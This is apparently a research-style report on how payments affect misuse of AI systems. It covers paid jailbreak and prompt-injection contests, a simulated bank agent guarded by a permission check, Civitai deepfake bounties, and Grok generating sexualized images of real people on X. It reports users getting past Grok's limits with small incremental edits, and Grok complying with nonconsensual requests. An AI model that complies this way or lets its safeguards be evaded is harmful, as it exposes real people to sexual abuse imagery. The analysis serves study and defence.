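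Freysa charged for each message and drew fewer than three attempts per person, though it offered far more money per attempt than the other contests. Those contests did not charge by the message, and their participants made hundreds of attempts each. The contests differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the fee, but the pattern fits the view of Freysa's makers that the cost discouraged people. It also suggests that a deployer can attract a lot of probing with a modest budget if attempts are free.

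At an average of 10 or 15 cents an attempt, few participants can have earned a reasonable wage. The averages cover a wide range, since Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Some of the others may also have taken part to practice, build a reputation or enjoy the challenge.

The success rates also need qualifying. In the contest published in 2026, participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. They also saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack, which a real attacker usually could not see. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers have since replaced both models.

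The most useful finding for a deployer thinking about payouts is that more paid attempts brought roughly proportionally more successes. Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of successes against attempts, and it rose in a roughly straight line for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find. Participants may have improved with practice while using up the easy targets, and these effects may have offset each other.

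The 2025 contest gives some idea of what happens when people copy successful attacks. Its organizers tried 4,700 of the best on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one try per rule, the models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules tested. With ten tries, most models broke nearly all of them. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the less resistant ones, so a copied attack could work on several companies' models.

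Neither contest had an unpaid control group working on the same models, so the totals show what paid participants found but not how much of their effort was due to the prizes. A deployer could measure the effect of prizes by offering them for only some targets, chosen at random.

### A prize that nobody could win

One contest varied its prizes by level. From March to August 2026, the company APort Technologies invited the public to attack an AI agent that made payments for a simulated bank. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, reported that participants made 4,371 usable attacks, nearly all in the first week. The first two of the five levels were a tutorial with no prize, and the other three offered $500, $1,000 and $5,000.

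Larger prizes did not consistently draw more attacks. The $5,000 level drew 853, fewer than the $1,000 level (1,293) or the unpaid second level (938), and the $500 level drew only 578. But these counts are a poor measure of how people respond to a bigger reward, because the levels also differed in their rules and difficulty. Someone who has concluded that a prize is out of reach will stop trying, however large it is.

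Nobody ever claimed the $5,000, because at the top level a program outside the model blocked every payment. When an AI agent decides to make a payment, it writes a request that names a recipient and an amount, and other software carries it out. The program checked each request against a written list of permissions before it could reach the bank, and at that level the list permitted no payments.

Uchibeke then replayed the attacks on 14 models, with and without this kind of check. At the top level without the check, payments went through in 5,362 of 22,320 trials, or 24%. That figure is a poor measure of how easily people can fool the models, because at that level the models were instructed to make the transfer and told that a guard would stop it. It does show that the check protected the prize and that the models' caution contributed little.

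The three middle levels are a fairer test because their lists allowed some recipients and excluded others. Without the check, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials (0.18%). With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 trials. A permitted payment still went through in 25,370 of those trials, so the check was not blocking everything. In the 68,970 cases where the same attack was tried on the same model with and without the check, money went to a forbidden recipient 105 times without it and never with it.

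The 140 failures came from only 24 of the 790 participants' sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Because many trials reuse one person's messages, Uchibeke treats sessions rather than trials as the sample and concludes only that the failure rate with the check in place is probably below 0.38% of sessions. Five of the 14 models sent nothing to a forbidden recipient even without the check.

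Uchibeke ran the test and founded the company that develops the check, which is an obvious conflict of interest. But the result depends on a simple count of where the money went, and he released the trial data and analysis code. The central finding also follows almost directly from the check's design, because a program that compares a name with a list is unaffected by how persuasive the message was.

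With the check in place, an attack earns money only if the model makes the forbidden request and the check lets it through, so the chance of success is the product of those two probabilities. If the check never lets the request through, the expected reward is zero however large the payout. A deployer that controls what the model is able to do can sometimes ensure this.

This only works for rules that a program can apply without judgment. Uchibeke acknowledges that such a check fails if the list is wrong, if someone finds a way around it, or if the forbidden act can't be written as a permission. It also doesn't assess whether a permitted payment is a good idea. In trials without the check, attacks at the $1,000 level led to a payment request 79% of the time. Nearly all of these requests named the approved recipient, and the check would have allowed those even if the stated reason was a lie.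 Freysa's makers could have protected their pot with a permission list, but that would have eliminated the game.

### Civitai's market in requests

Civitai's bounties are much harder to police than bank transfers. A bank can check a transfer's recipient against a list, but a person or another model has to judge whether an image or a piece of text is a fake photograph or an insult. The site had about 3 million registered users by November 2024.

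404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* found that many of the first bounties posted by members aimed to recreate celebrities and social media influencers, nearly all of them women. At least one targeted someone with no significant public presence online. An influencer who learned of a bounty for her likeness told the reporters she was very afraid of what it could become.

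Ghosh and colleagues later used an automated browser to save every public bounty page they could reach, covering October 15, 2023 to January 30, 2025, and kept the 4,847 bounties with complete records. They visited each page once to see the example images and again with the site's blurring switched on to see how explicit Civitai had rated each image. They counted a bounty as not safe for work if any of its images was rated R or above. They then used GPT-4.1 to sort the remaining bounties by theme, and a person checked every bounty it flagged as a request for a real individual.

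Supporters awarded 84.1% of the bounties, 14.4% expired and the rest were still open. By Civitai's ratings, 43% of the bounties were not safe for work. Including those that asked for explicit material in words but had only mild example images raises the share to 48%. By September 2024, more than half of each week's new bounties were explicit, and that share was still rising when the data ended.

Most of this was not misuse, because Civitai allowed adult content. The trend also doesn't show that payments created the demand. An earlier study that Ghosh and colleagues cite examined 6 million prompts from the site and found a strong preference for explicit images among users who were just making pictures. Bounties may have given people a new way to get images they already wanted.

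The payments were small, but a few dollars was often enough to get a stranger to do the work. Explicit bounties paid $6.00 on average and the others $5.30, a gap of 70 cents when individual payments commonly varied by about $10. That gap understates the incentive within a bounty, because a supporter who asks for an explicit picture of an actress won't pay for something else. Recorded payments totaled about $27,300 over 15 months, well short of Freysa's single prize. The true total is higher, because some supporters wrote in the comments about paying additional entrants privately.

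### Requests for real people

Ghosh and colleagues confirmed 323 requests for images of real people, about 7% of the total. Women were the target in 289 and men in 31. Most targets were actresses and actors, and smaller groups included influencers and adult performers. Only 24 requests counted as explicit, but that is probably too low because GPT-4.1 refused to process the most graphic images. The researchers therefore had to look for real people in explicit bounties using only titles and descriptions.

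Civitai changed its rules during the study. At first, members could request a real person's likeness if the images were suitable for work and the use was not commercial, but in August 2024 the site banned all bounties for real people. The 24 explicit requests broke the rules no matter when members posted them, while the other 299 broke them only if they came after the ban. The requests continued, and both kinds were still on the site when the researchers wrote up their results, which were published in January 2026.

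Before the ban, the site's main safeguard was a notice on the bounty page that stated the rule and told the person depicted how to ask for removal. It appeared on 85.6% of the milder requests but only 58.3% (14 of 24) of the explicit ones. That is a small sample, but the explicit requests were the most likely to hurt someone. A notice also does little for a person who doesn't know the page exists.

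The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of the bounties for real people, modestly more than their share of safe-for-work bounties (53%) and explicit ones (49%). A site could therefore cover more than half of the requests for real people by reviewing a fairly small group of accounts, without having to understand every picture.

Most of the bounties, 2,984 of the 4,847, asked for a LoRA add-on, which does something different from a successful jailbreak. A jailbreak gets a chatbot to do something it is able to do but refuses, such as insult a teacher. The open image models that Civitai's members build on are not trained to refuse requests as chatbots are. Often they fail to produce a convincing picture of a particular person only because they never learned the face. A LoRA teaches them the face, and then nearly every request succeeds. Even if the bounty asked only for mild pictures, other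 people can use the file to make explicit ones.

The bounties are therefore weak evidence about whether payouts undo a model's training, because there was often little training to undo. They are better evidence that people will openly advertise for forbidden outputs, and that others will compete to supply them, when a site provides a way to post requests and a currency for payment.

The bounties also accounted for a small part of the supply of deepfake models. Earlier research that Ghosh and colleagues cite found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of models for making deepfakes on Civitai. Of these, 96% targeted women, and together they had been downloaded close to 15 million times since November 2022. Even if each of the 323 bounties had produced ten variants, more than 90% would have come from people who weren't paid through a bounty. *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner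 and Cetinić, 2026) examines more than 40 million images and 230,000 models from the site. It likewise connects nonconsensual deepfakes to the ease of personalizing a model, whether or not anyone pays for it.

### What Civitai has changed since

Companies that handle Civitai's own money forced larger changes than the bounty ban had. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the site stopped members from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, 404 Media reported. Then in May, the site lost its card processor, and members could no longer buy buzz by card from May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, Civitai banned models made to depict real people anywhere on the site. It cited new laws in the United States and Europe as part of the reason, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of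 Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

By then the files were easy to move. Members organized to save them before the ban took effect, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 on another large site for sharing AI models. It is unknown how many of them began as bounties. But the episode illustrates a disadvantage of paying for tools rather than single pictures, since a deployer that changes its mind can stop the payments but can't recall the tools.

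Civitai still runs bounties. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the site's weekly change log, lists several new restrictions from October 2026. Supporters can no longer award a bounty to their own entry, and an entry doesn't win if its files already belong to another creator's model. Buzz that a member receives from another member counts toward a cash payout only to the extent that it exceeds what they sent that person. These rules address copying and members sending money back and forth, but they don't restrict what people can request through a bounty.

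The site has also split into civitai.com, which blocks mature content, and civitai.red, which permits it under separate terms. In November 2026 Civitai added a service that lets members hire a particular creator to make, for example, a LoRA or a music video. The site holds the buyer's buzz until the buyer accepts the work, and releases it to the creator 48 hours later. Unlike someone competing for a bounty, a creator with a commission has no rivals and knows the money is already set aside. The same price is therefore worth more to them, so a buyer may be able to get an improper request filled for less.

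## Did X's payments to creators reward misuse of Grok?

A Civitai bounty pays for a specified picture, whereas X's revenue sharing used a formula to pay creators for attention. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualized images, and within two weeks Grok had posted millions of sexualized images. Most requests to Grok appeared in replies, and X's formula at the time paid for replies, so the scheme could have paid some of the people responsible. It is much harder to tell whether it did, or whether the money changed how many people took part.

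### What X paid for

X started sharing revenue with creators in July 2023. At first, creators received part of the income from ads shown among the replies to their posts, according to YugaTech. To qualify, an account needed a paid subscription, 500 followers and 15 million impressions (views) over three months. X soon lowered the impressions requirement to 5 million, Social Media Today reported. The payments could be small. A reporter for Fortune (2023) who signed up after the change received $25.

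That formula gave people little reason to reply to someone else's post, because ads in a busy thread mainly earned money for whoever had started it. In October 2024, X announced that it would instead pay creators according to how much Premium subscribers engaged with their posts. Influencer Marketing Hub's *X (Twitter) Ads Revenue Sharing* dates the switch to November 8, 2024. Under the new rule, which was still in force when the image episode began, a reply could earn money for the person who wrote it.

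Few accounts qualified for payments. X's help page, *Creator Revenue Sharing*, lists conditions including a Premium subscription, at least 5 million organic impressions in the past three months (about 55,000 a day) and at least 500 verified followers. Creators must also prove their identity, and X pays them every two weeks once they have earned at least $30. X says it will suspend an account from the scheme if it has evidence that the account may have broken its rules, so on paper a creator who misused Grok risked losing this income.

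X changed its payout formula again during the episode. On January 16, 2026, it said it had more than doubled the revenue sharing pool (PPC Land, 2026). Earnings would now depend only on views from Premium subscribers in their home feeds, and replies would stop counting on January 19. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said about half of reply spam had come from people "gaming the rev share program" through Telegram groups. X closed the scheme in September 2026 and replaced it with another.

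### The image episode

In December 2025, Grok gained a feature that edits photographs. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) reports that anyone who wanted to make and spread a sexualized fake of someone previously had to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, the photograph was often already in the thread, and Grok replied there publicly. A single short post replaced all four steps, so an attempt took only a few seconds of typing.

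Use of the feature rose sharply on December 31, after Elon Musk shared a picture of himself that Grok had made. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts. It posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from December 31 to January 8.

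Most people who called on Grok did so under someone else's post. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions were requests for an image.

By January 3, the Grok account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" in a post, according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. X's first restriction was a paywall, which Conger and colleagues date to January 8. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reported that the Grok account announced it on January 9. Users who tried to generate an image in a reply got a message telling them to subscribe, which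 cost $8 a month, according to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*.

Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that the paywall placed no meaningful limit on the model itself, and that offenders could give false details or use temporary payment methods. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), was somewhat more positive, arguing that billing information makes users easier to trace and makes it harder for them to return after a ban. But it also found that Grok's separate website still produced such images for anyone, without a login or a payment card.

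On January 14, X announced a stricter limit. DW reported that, according to X's safety team, "technological measures" would prevent the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. By then, regulators in several countries had opened investigations. The new limit did not cover Grok's own app or website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual images in private.

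### Four counts of different things

Researchers measured the images in several ways. The table shows four of the counts, including one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

| Source | Period | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec 25 – Jan 1 | 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan 1 – 7 | 525,000 images | Sexualized images of women | at least 41% |
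| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec 29 – Jan 8 | 20,000 images | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | Feb 19 – Mar 27 | 50,041 conversations | Sexualized images of real people that a user explicitly requested | 3% |

The campaign group drew a random sample of 20,000 images and used AI to help sort it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of them as sexualized and applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images to estimate that 3,002,712 were sexualized. The sample included 101 sexualized images that probably showed children, which implies about 23,000 overall. Musk had sued the group in 2023 over earlier research on X, and an appeal was still pending.

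The newspaper's independent count is a reason to trust the scale. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked some by hand. They found that 41% of images were sexual images of women and applied that share to 4.4 million images to estimate a total of 1.8 million. Their figure is lower partly because it leaves out men and uses a conservative method. Nolan reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, watched the Grok account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, or 160,000 a day. The newspaper's total averages about 200,000 a day. The five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

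None of these early counts measures misuse directly. The campaign group counted images of anyone in swimwear or underwear, and AFP noted in *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) that the group did not say how many were made without the consent of the person shown. Some users had asked Grok to edit pictures of themselves. The number of abusive images was therefore smaller than the estimated three million sexualized images, by an unknown amount.

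Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok by checking its page of replies at random times, and kept those in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user appeared to explicitly ask for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok appeared to comply. One of the researchers reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with images. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

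The 65% and 3% figures don't show that abuse fell, because they measure different things. The first is a share of images, judged by what they looked like, whoever they showed and whoever had asked for them. The second is a share of conversations, and counts only those with a real person, an explicit request and a human reviewer's agreement. The reviewer alone removed 42% of what the AI model had flagged. The later sample also comes entirely from after the paywall and the January 14 limit, and the researchers had no earlier data to which they could apply the same definition. They state that they cannot tell whether the problem grew or shrank.

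Missing images explain little of the gap. The researchers could not retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had removed them. Even if all of these conversations had been abusive, the share would still have been under 6%.

The evidence is stronger that people used Grok less for images of any kind. At the end of December, at least a quarter of mentions were requests for an image. In the later sample, only 2.5% of conversations contained an image by Grok. These figures aren't exactly comparable either, since the first counts requests and the second counts results, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

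### Signs that money played a part

The Guardian (2026) reported on January 8 that some of the posts came from Premium accounts with large followings, and set out the thresholds for revenue sharing. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, which on X generally means they paid for a subscription. These accounts met at least one condition for revenue sharing.

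That shows opportunity, but people with Premium accounts can misuse Grok for reasons unrelated to payouts. Subscribers were also common among Grok's users before the episode. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, studied public exchanges with Grok between August and November 2025 and found that about 20% of the people who used it were verified. To show that the payments encouraged misuse, one would need to find that eligible accounts made such requests more often than similar ineligible accounts, and nobody has published that comparison.

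Bier's remark about reply spam is stronger evidence that payouts affected behavior on X. If he was right, people organized in groups to write replies for money under the formula in force in early January. A request to Grok was an easy reply to write, and it produced an image that might draw a reaction. But Bier published no data with his claim, and he was talking about spam in general, without connecting it to Grok.

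One creator in the scheme told Check My Ads, a group that monitors online advertising, that he constantly adjusted what he posted to keep getting paid. He avoided certain subjects because X could remove advertisements from his posts or reduce their reach. His account supports the view that payouts change what people post, but it also suggests that an established creator might have avoided the images to protect his income.

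Some people clearly joined the trend because they expected the images to attract an audience. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported that by about January 9, adult performers asking Grok to edit their own pictures appeared to account for a sizable part of the visible images. These performers consented to the edits, so their posts are poor examples of abuse, and the attention may have been worth more to them as advertising for work sold elsewhere than as payments from X.

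X itself may have benefited too. On January 6, Bier posted that a surge in traffic over four days had produced the highest engagement in X's history. Conger and colleagues point out that he did not mention the images. The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was also in the news that week, and Indicator described how fakes about it clogged social media feeds. It is therefore unclear from the record how much engagement the images generated. If they generated a lot, this would help explain why X was slow to restrict the feature, but it would not show that users were seeking payouts.

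No published account identifies anyone X paid for a post that misused Grok. Even creators might struggle to tell whether such a post earned them money, because X showed them their earnings only after each payout period and gave no running total, according to Influencer Marketing Hub. The only person publicly reported to have lost money over the episode is St. Clair, a target of the images. She said that X withdrew her right to earn from her posts after she complained, Indicator reported.

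### Reasons to doubt that it mattered much

Most people who called on Grok were ineligible for X's revenue sharing, which required a subscription and at least 500 verified followers. If about 20% of Grok's users had a subscription, the first condition alone excluded the other 80%. Half of the users in Mei and colleagues' sample had 184 followers or fewer, too few to meet the second.

The paywall provides a rough check on this. It shut out only people without a subscription, none of whom qualified for payouts, and everyone in the payout scheme could carry on as before. Yet the number of images dropped significantly, according to Conger and colleagues, so a large share of them probably came from people X could not have paid. The size of that share is uncertain, because some of the drop may have come from subscribers who had lost interest or feared the police.

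Few people saw a typical reply by Grok. Mei and colleagues checked the views on its replies 48 hours after collecting them and found that half had 20 or fewer. The posts at the top of the same threads had a median of 39,304 views. The requests usually came hours after the original post, when most readers had moved on, and from people with fewer followers than the post's author.

At these view counts, earnings were probably tiny. Grok's replies averaged 147 views, but a few popular ones raised that average. At TikTok's top rate of $1 per 1,000 views, 147 views would be worth about 15 cents and 20 views about 2 cents. X probably paid much less. Fortune's reporter had to reach 5 million impressions in three months to qualify and received $25, though under the earlier formula.

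The view counts are limited evidence about January. They predate the editing feature, when only 0.1% of Grok's posts contained media, so they describe almost only text. Images may have drawn far more views. The study also measured views of Grok's replies, while X paid users for engagement with their own replies. A user could save an image and publish it as a new post, which might reach many more people. Someone with a large following could also reasonably expect more views than average.

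The timing is also hard to explain by money. X had been paying for replies since November 2024 and did not change the payments in the last days of December 2025, when the number of images multiplied. But Grok had gained the ability to edit photographs, and Musk, the platform's owner, had publicly shown what the feature could do. He kept promoting it, and Indicator counted at least 30 celebratory posts about Grok that he published or reshared on January 7 and 8. An unchanged payout can make people respond more strongly to a new tool, but it cannot by itself account for a fourteenfold rise in nine days.

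People also had motives other than payment. The Centre for Information Resilience examined 1,625 requests for abusive images, all collected within one hour on January 7. Nearly all of the requests about women were sexual, while those about men were more often meant to humiliate. More than half of all the requests used similar or repeated wording, which suggested to the analysts that groups were ganging up on their targets. The analysts searched by keyword, so their sample cannot show how common abuse was, but it gives an idea of what the abusers wanted.

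The choice of targets also suggests this. Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed recognizable public figures. Someone seeking money from views would have good reason to pick a celebrity, though a popular post by an ordinary person could also bring an audience. Fontana and colleagues found more public targets in February and March, when celebrities and content creators made up about half of the targets. That breakdown is unreliable because the AI model that categorized the targets was right only 52% of the time in a check.

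Many people preferred to make the images privately on Grok's app and website, where they got no views and so could not be paid. Indicator quoted a Telegram user who complained that too many people were using Grok in public and that this would spoil it for everyone else. Customers pay millions to other websites that make sexualized fakes, so it is difficult to argue that people need to be paid to request them.

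Misuse also continued after replies had stopped earning money. All 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed date from at least a month after the rule change. They involved 839 users, of whom 170 came back at least once and accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20%, or about 34 cases each, in only a sample of Grok's conversations. Some of these people may have reposted the results in the hope of earning from the home feed, but the replies themselves earned nothing. Users also sent Grok a wave of "vulgar" requests in March 2026, while the same rule was in force. In September, *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the Canadian Center for Child Protection had found Grok still generating banned content.

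### Was there any training to undo?

Even if the payouts encouraged misuse, Grok would be an odd test of whether payouts can undo the training of an aligned model. Musk's companies sold it as more permissive than its competitors. It typically refused requests for nudity but complied when users asked for revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. So in January, people could get much of what they wanted without having to get around a refusal.

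The requests could still be misuse. CIR notes that X's terms prohibited sexualized content made without consent, and that British law made it a crime to share some of these images. The model's behavior did not follow its own company's rules. The success rate q for such requests was high, so the break-even reward only had to make up for a little more than the effort of typing one. A payout of a few cents could have been enough for an eligible user, but so could a moment's amusement, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of payouts.

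xAI both made Grok and owned X, so there was no outside developer whose wishes the payments could work against. Musk had complained at a meeting before the episode about restrictions on Grok's image and video tools, according to a CNN report that Indicator summarized. That suggests the owner himself saw some of the refusals as the problem.

The weeks after January 14 come closer to a real test, because X had announced a clear limit. Users still got past it, and Fontana and colleagues found that they often did so through small edits to clothing, pose or setting that could look harmless one at a time. But the study included only conversations in which Grok had produced an image, so it cannot show what share of forbidden requests succeeded. It is also unclear whether X had retrained the model or put a filter around it. By that time X no longer paid for replies, so the firm limit and the payments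 overlapped for at most a few days.

### Why the January rule change settles little

Comparing Grok's use before and after January 19, when X stopped paying creators for replies, would not isolate the effect of the payments, because too much else changed within three weeks.

| Date | What changed | Likely effect on sexualized requests |
|---|---|---|
| December 31 | Musk promoted image editing | More people tried it |
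| January 8–9 | X limited image generation in replies to subscribers | Fewer requests from everyone else |
| January 14 | X blocked certain edits of real people | Fewer successes |
| January 16 | X announced that it had more than doubled the payout pool | Larger rewards for posts in the home feed |
| January 19 | X stopped paying for replies | Smaller rewards for replies |

Abuse of Grok on X probably fell after January 19, but the paywall, the block on edits, fear of prosecution and the usual fading of social media trends would have reduced it even if the payments had stayed the same. The two changes to the payments ended the reward for users who wrote replies, but those who put the resulting images in posts of their own might have earned more than before. Fontana and colleagues began collecting data only on February 19, a month after the last of these changes, and their data can't be used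 to separate the effects of these causes.

X could run a more informative comparison with its own records. The limits on images applied to all subscribers, but only some of them were in the payout scheme. If scheme members cut back on such requests after January 19 by more than other subscribers with similar audiences did, the payments would be a likely reason. X could also compare accounts that narrowly reached 5 million impressions with those that narrowly missed. The two groups should be alike in most respects except that only one could earn money, although some people near the line may have posted more to cross it. Outsiders can't easily make these comparisons. Fontana and colleagues asked X for research access in late 2025 under a European law, and the company declined.

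X's records could also show whether the scheme rewarded misuse, that is, whether an eligible user could expect to earn more from a sexualized request than from an ordinary reply. That may well have been true for some large accounts in early January, when such images were drawing attention and X had not yet blocked them. But no one has compared what the two kinds of post earned.

The available evidence does not show that X's payments to creators caused the misuse of Grok. The payments plausibly added to it, since X's own head of product blamed them for much of the spam in replies. They probably did not start the misuse or account for most of it, because the surge followed a new feature and Musk's promotion of it, and many of the people involved could not have joined the payment scheme.

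## Does paying for attention change what people post?

Only X can see whether its payments changed what creators asked Grok to do. Researchers have better evidence from other platforms on whether people post differently once attention earns them money. But nearly all of it concerns posts that people wrote themselves, and most of those posts broke no rules.

### When only part of a job can be measured

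The basic theory comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), who studied jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well, but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher paid by test scores has a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and more on test practice. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher went further and gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

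In the model, a worker (the agent) divides effort between a task that the employer (the principal) can measure and one that it can't. The employer chooses a rate of pay, a, for measured results. If the measurement is accurate and the worker does some of both tasks, the best rate is

a = B₁ − kB₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the corresponding value for the unmeasured task. The number k is how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one.

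Suppose an extra unit of measured effort is worth $1 and displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort. If a unit of unmeasured effort is also worth $1, the employer should pay 50 cents per unit of measured effort. If unmeasured effort is worth $3 a unit, the best rate is minus 50 cents, so any bonus would leave the employer worse off. An inaccurate measure pulls the best rate closer to zero, because pay then depends partly on luck and workers dislike the risk.

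The two tasks can also help each other. If checking facts makes a post more popular as well as more accurate, k may be negative, and paying for popularity will produce more checking. The theory therefore doesn't predict that paying for attention always lowers quality. The effect depends on k, which researchers have to estimate for each kind of work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best bonus is zero. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Effort spent on speed takes away from effort spent on detail, so any bonus for speed leads the builder to put everything into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, so a fixed fee works better. That assumption fits social media, where people posted for years before platforms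 paid them.

On a platform that pays by the view, views are the measured task, and accuracy and respect for the rules are much harder to measure. But the model mainly describes a worker who neglects the unmeasured task. A more recent model better fits a user who gets a chatbot to insult a teacher, because that user is adding something harmful because it draws views.

### Cheap tricks and costly quality

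Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model a platform on which creators compete to have their posts recommended. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality, w_costly, and how far to use tricks such as offensive or sensational language, w_cheap. In their simplest example, a viewer gets the following utility from a post:

u(w,t) = w_costly − w_cheap/t + α

Here t is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, and α is what the viewer gets from a post made with no effort. Engagement is w_costly + w_cheap, so it rises equally with both. The creator's cost is w_costly + γw_cheap, where γ is below 1 because a few sensational words take less work than checking facts. The platform recommends the post with the highest engagement among those that give the viewer a utility of at least zero, since the viewer would skip the rest. The creator of the recommended post receives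 a reward of 1, which could be money or recognition.

The table shows some possible posts when t is 2, α is 1 and γ is 0.1.

| Post | Quality | Tricks | Creator's cost | Engagement | Viewer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Careful | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Sensational | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Too sensational | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Careful and sensational | 0.5 | 3 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0 |

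The careful post is best for the viewer. The platform would instead recommend the last post, which takes its creator the same effort and gets more than four times the engagement, even though reading it leaves the viewer no better off than reading nothing.

The last two posts also show why tricks and quality can rise together. At three units of tricks, a post with no quality loses the viewer, and half a unit of quality is just enough to keep them. In general, a creator who uses w_cheap units of tricks needs quality of at least max(0, w_cheap/t − α) to keep the viewer. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all viewers have the same tolerance and tricks take some effort, posts with more tricks never have lower quality in equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy.

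Their evidence for this from real posts is weak. They used a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets in their feeds by how angry the writer seemed, and compared the ratings with the tweets' likes. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in feeds that Twitter ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological feeds. But likes are a doubtful measure of quality. If anger itself attracts likes, the same pattern would appear even if the angry tweets were no better than the others.

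### When ranking by engagement serves viewers badly

With two creators and the same values of t and α, we can solve for the equilibrium under different ranking rules. The next table gives averages for the post the viewer sees.

| Ranking rule | Quality | Tricks | Viewer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, tricks free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Engagement, tricks cheap (γ = 0.1) | 0.39 | 2.76 | 0.01 |
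| Engagement, tricks costlier (γ = 0.5) | 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Choosing posts at random gives creators no reason to make an effort or to use tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all viewers have the same tolerance and α is above zero, viewers always do better under random choice than under ranking by engagement. With two kinds of viewers, a version of the model based on viewing time can favor either rule. Ranking by quality does best in the table, but a platform usually can't observe quality directly.

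Quality falls as tricks take more effort, because creators have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove this too, and suggest that platforms publish their ranking formulas so that creators waste less effort gaming them. In the example, though, viewers are better off when tricks are harder, because the drop in tricks more than makes up for the lost quality. A deployer concerned mainly with harm would therefore still want tricks to be hard.

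A larger payout raises the reward for winning. If the reward in the example doubled from 1 to 2 with γ at 0.1, tricks in the most extreme posts would rise from 3.33 units to 5, and quality from 0.67 to 1.5. The model predicts that paying more for attention will increase both.

The equation has no term for the teacher in the invented case, who isn't a viewer, and that omission matters for misuse. Viewers limit the tricks because they stop reading when a post becomes too unpleasant for them. If they enjoy seeing the teacher insulted, t is high and creators have little reason to hold back.

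### Bloggers who joined an advertising program

The best-documented test of these predictions comes from China. In September 2007 the portal Sina.com announced, without warning, that it would give bloggers half the income from ads on their pages. Sun and Zhu (2013), in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, compared 4,200 bloggers who joined after the program opened to everyone in April 2008 with 26,974 who didn't join. The data covered 4.4 million posts from May 2007 to January 2009.

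A post counted as popular if it carried one of the 150 most viewed tags of the month. Before the announcement, 27.9% of posts by future participants were popular, compared with 12.1% of posts by other bloggers. Once the program was open to all, the figures were 41.2% and 12.5%. About half of the increase came from three subjects: the stock market, celebrities and salacious material. Salacious posts rose from 5.7% to 8.3% of participants' posts, while their share of other bloggers' posts fell slightly. Chinese law banned nudity and explicit descriptions of sex, so these posts were suggestive at most.

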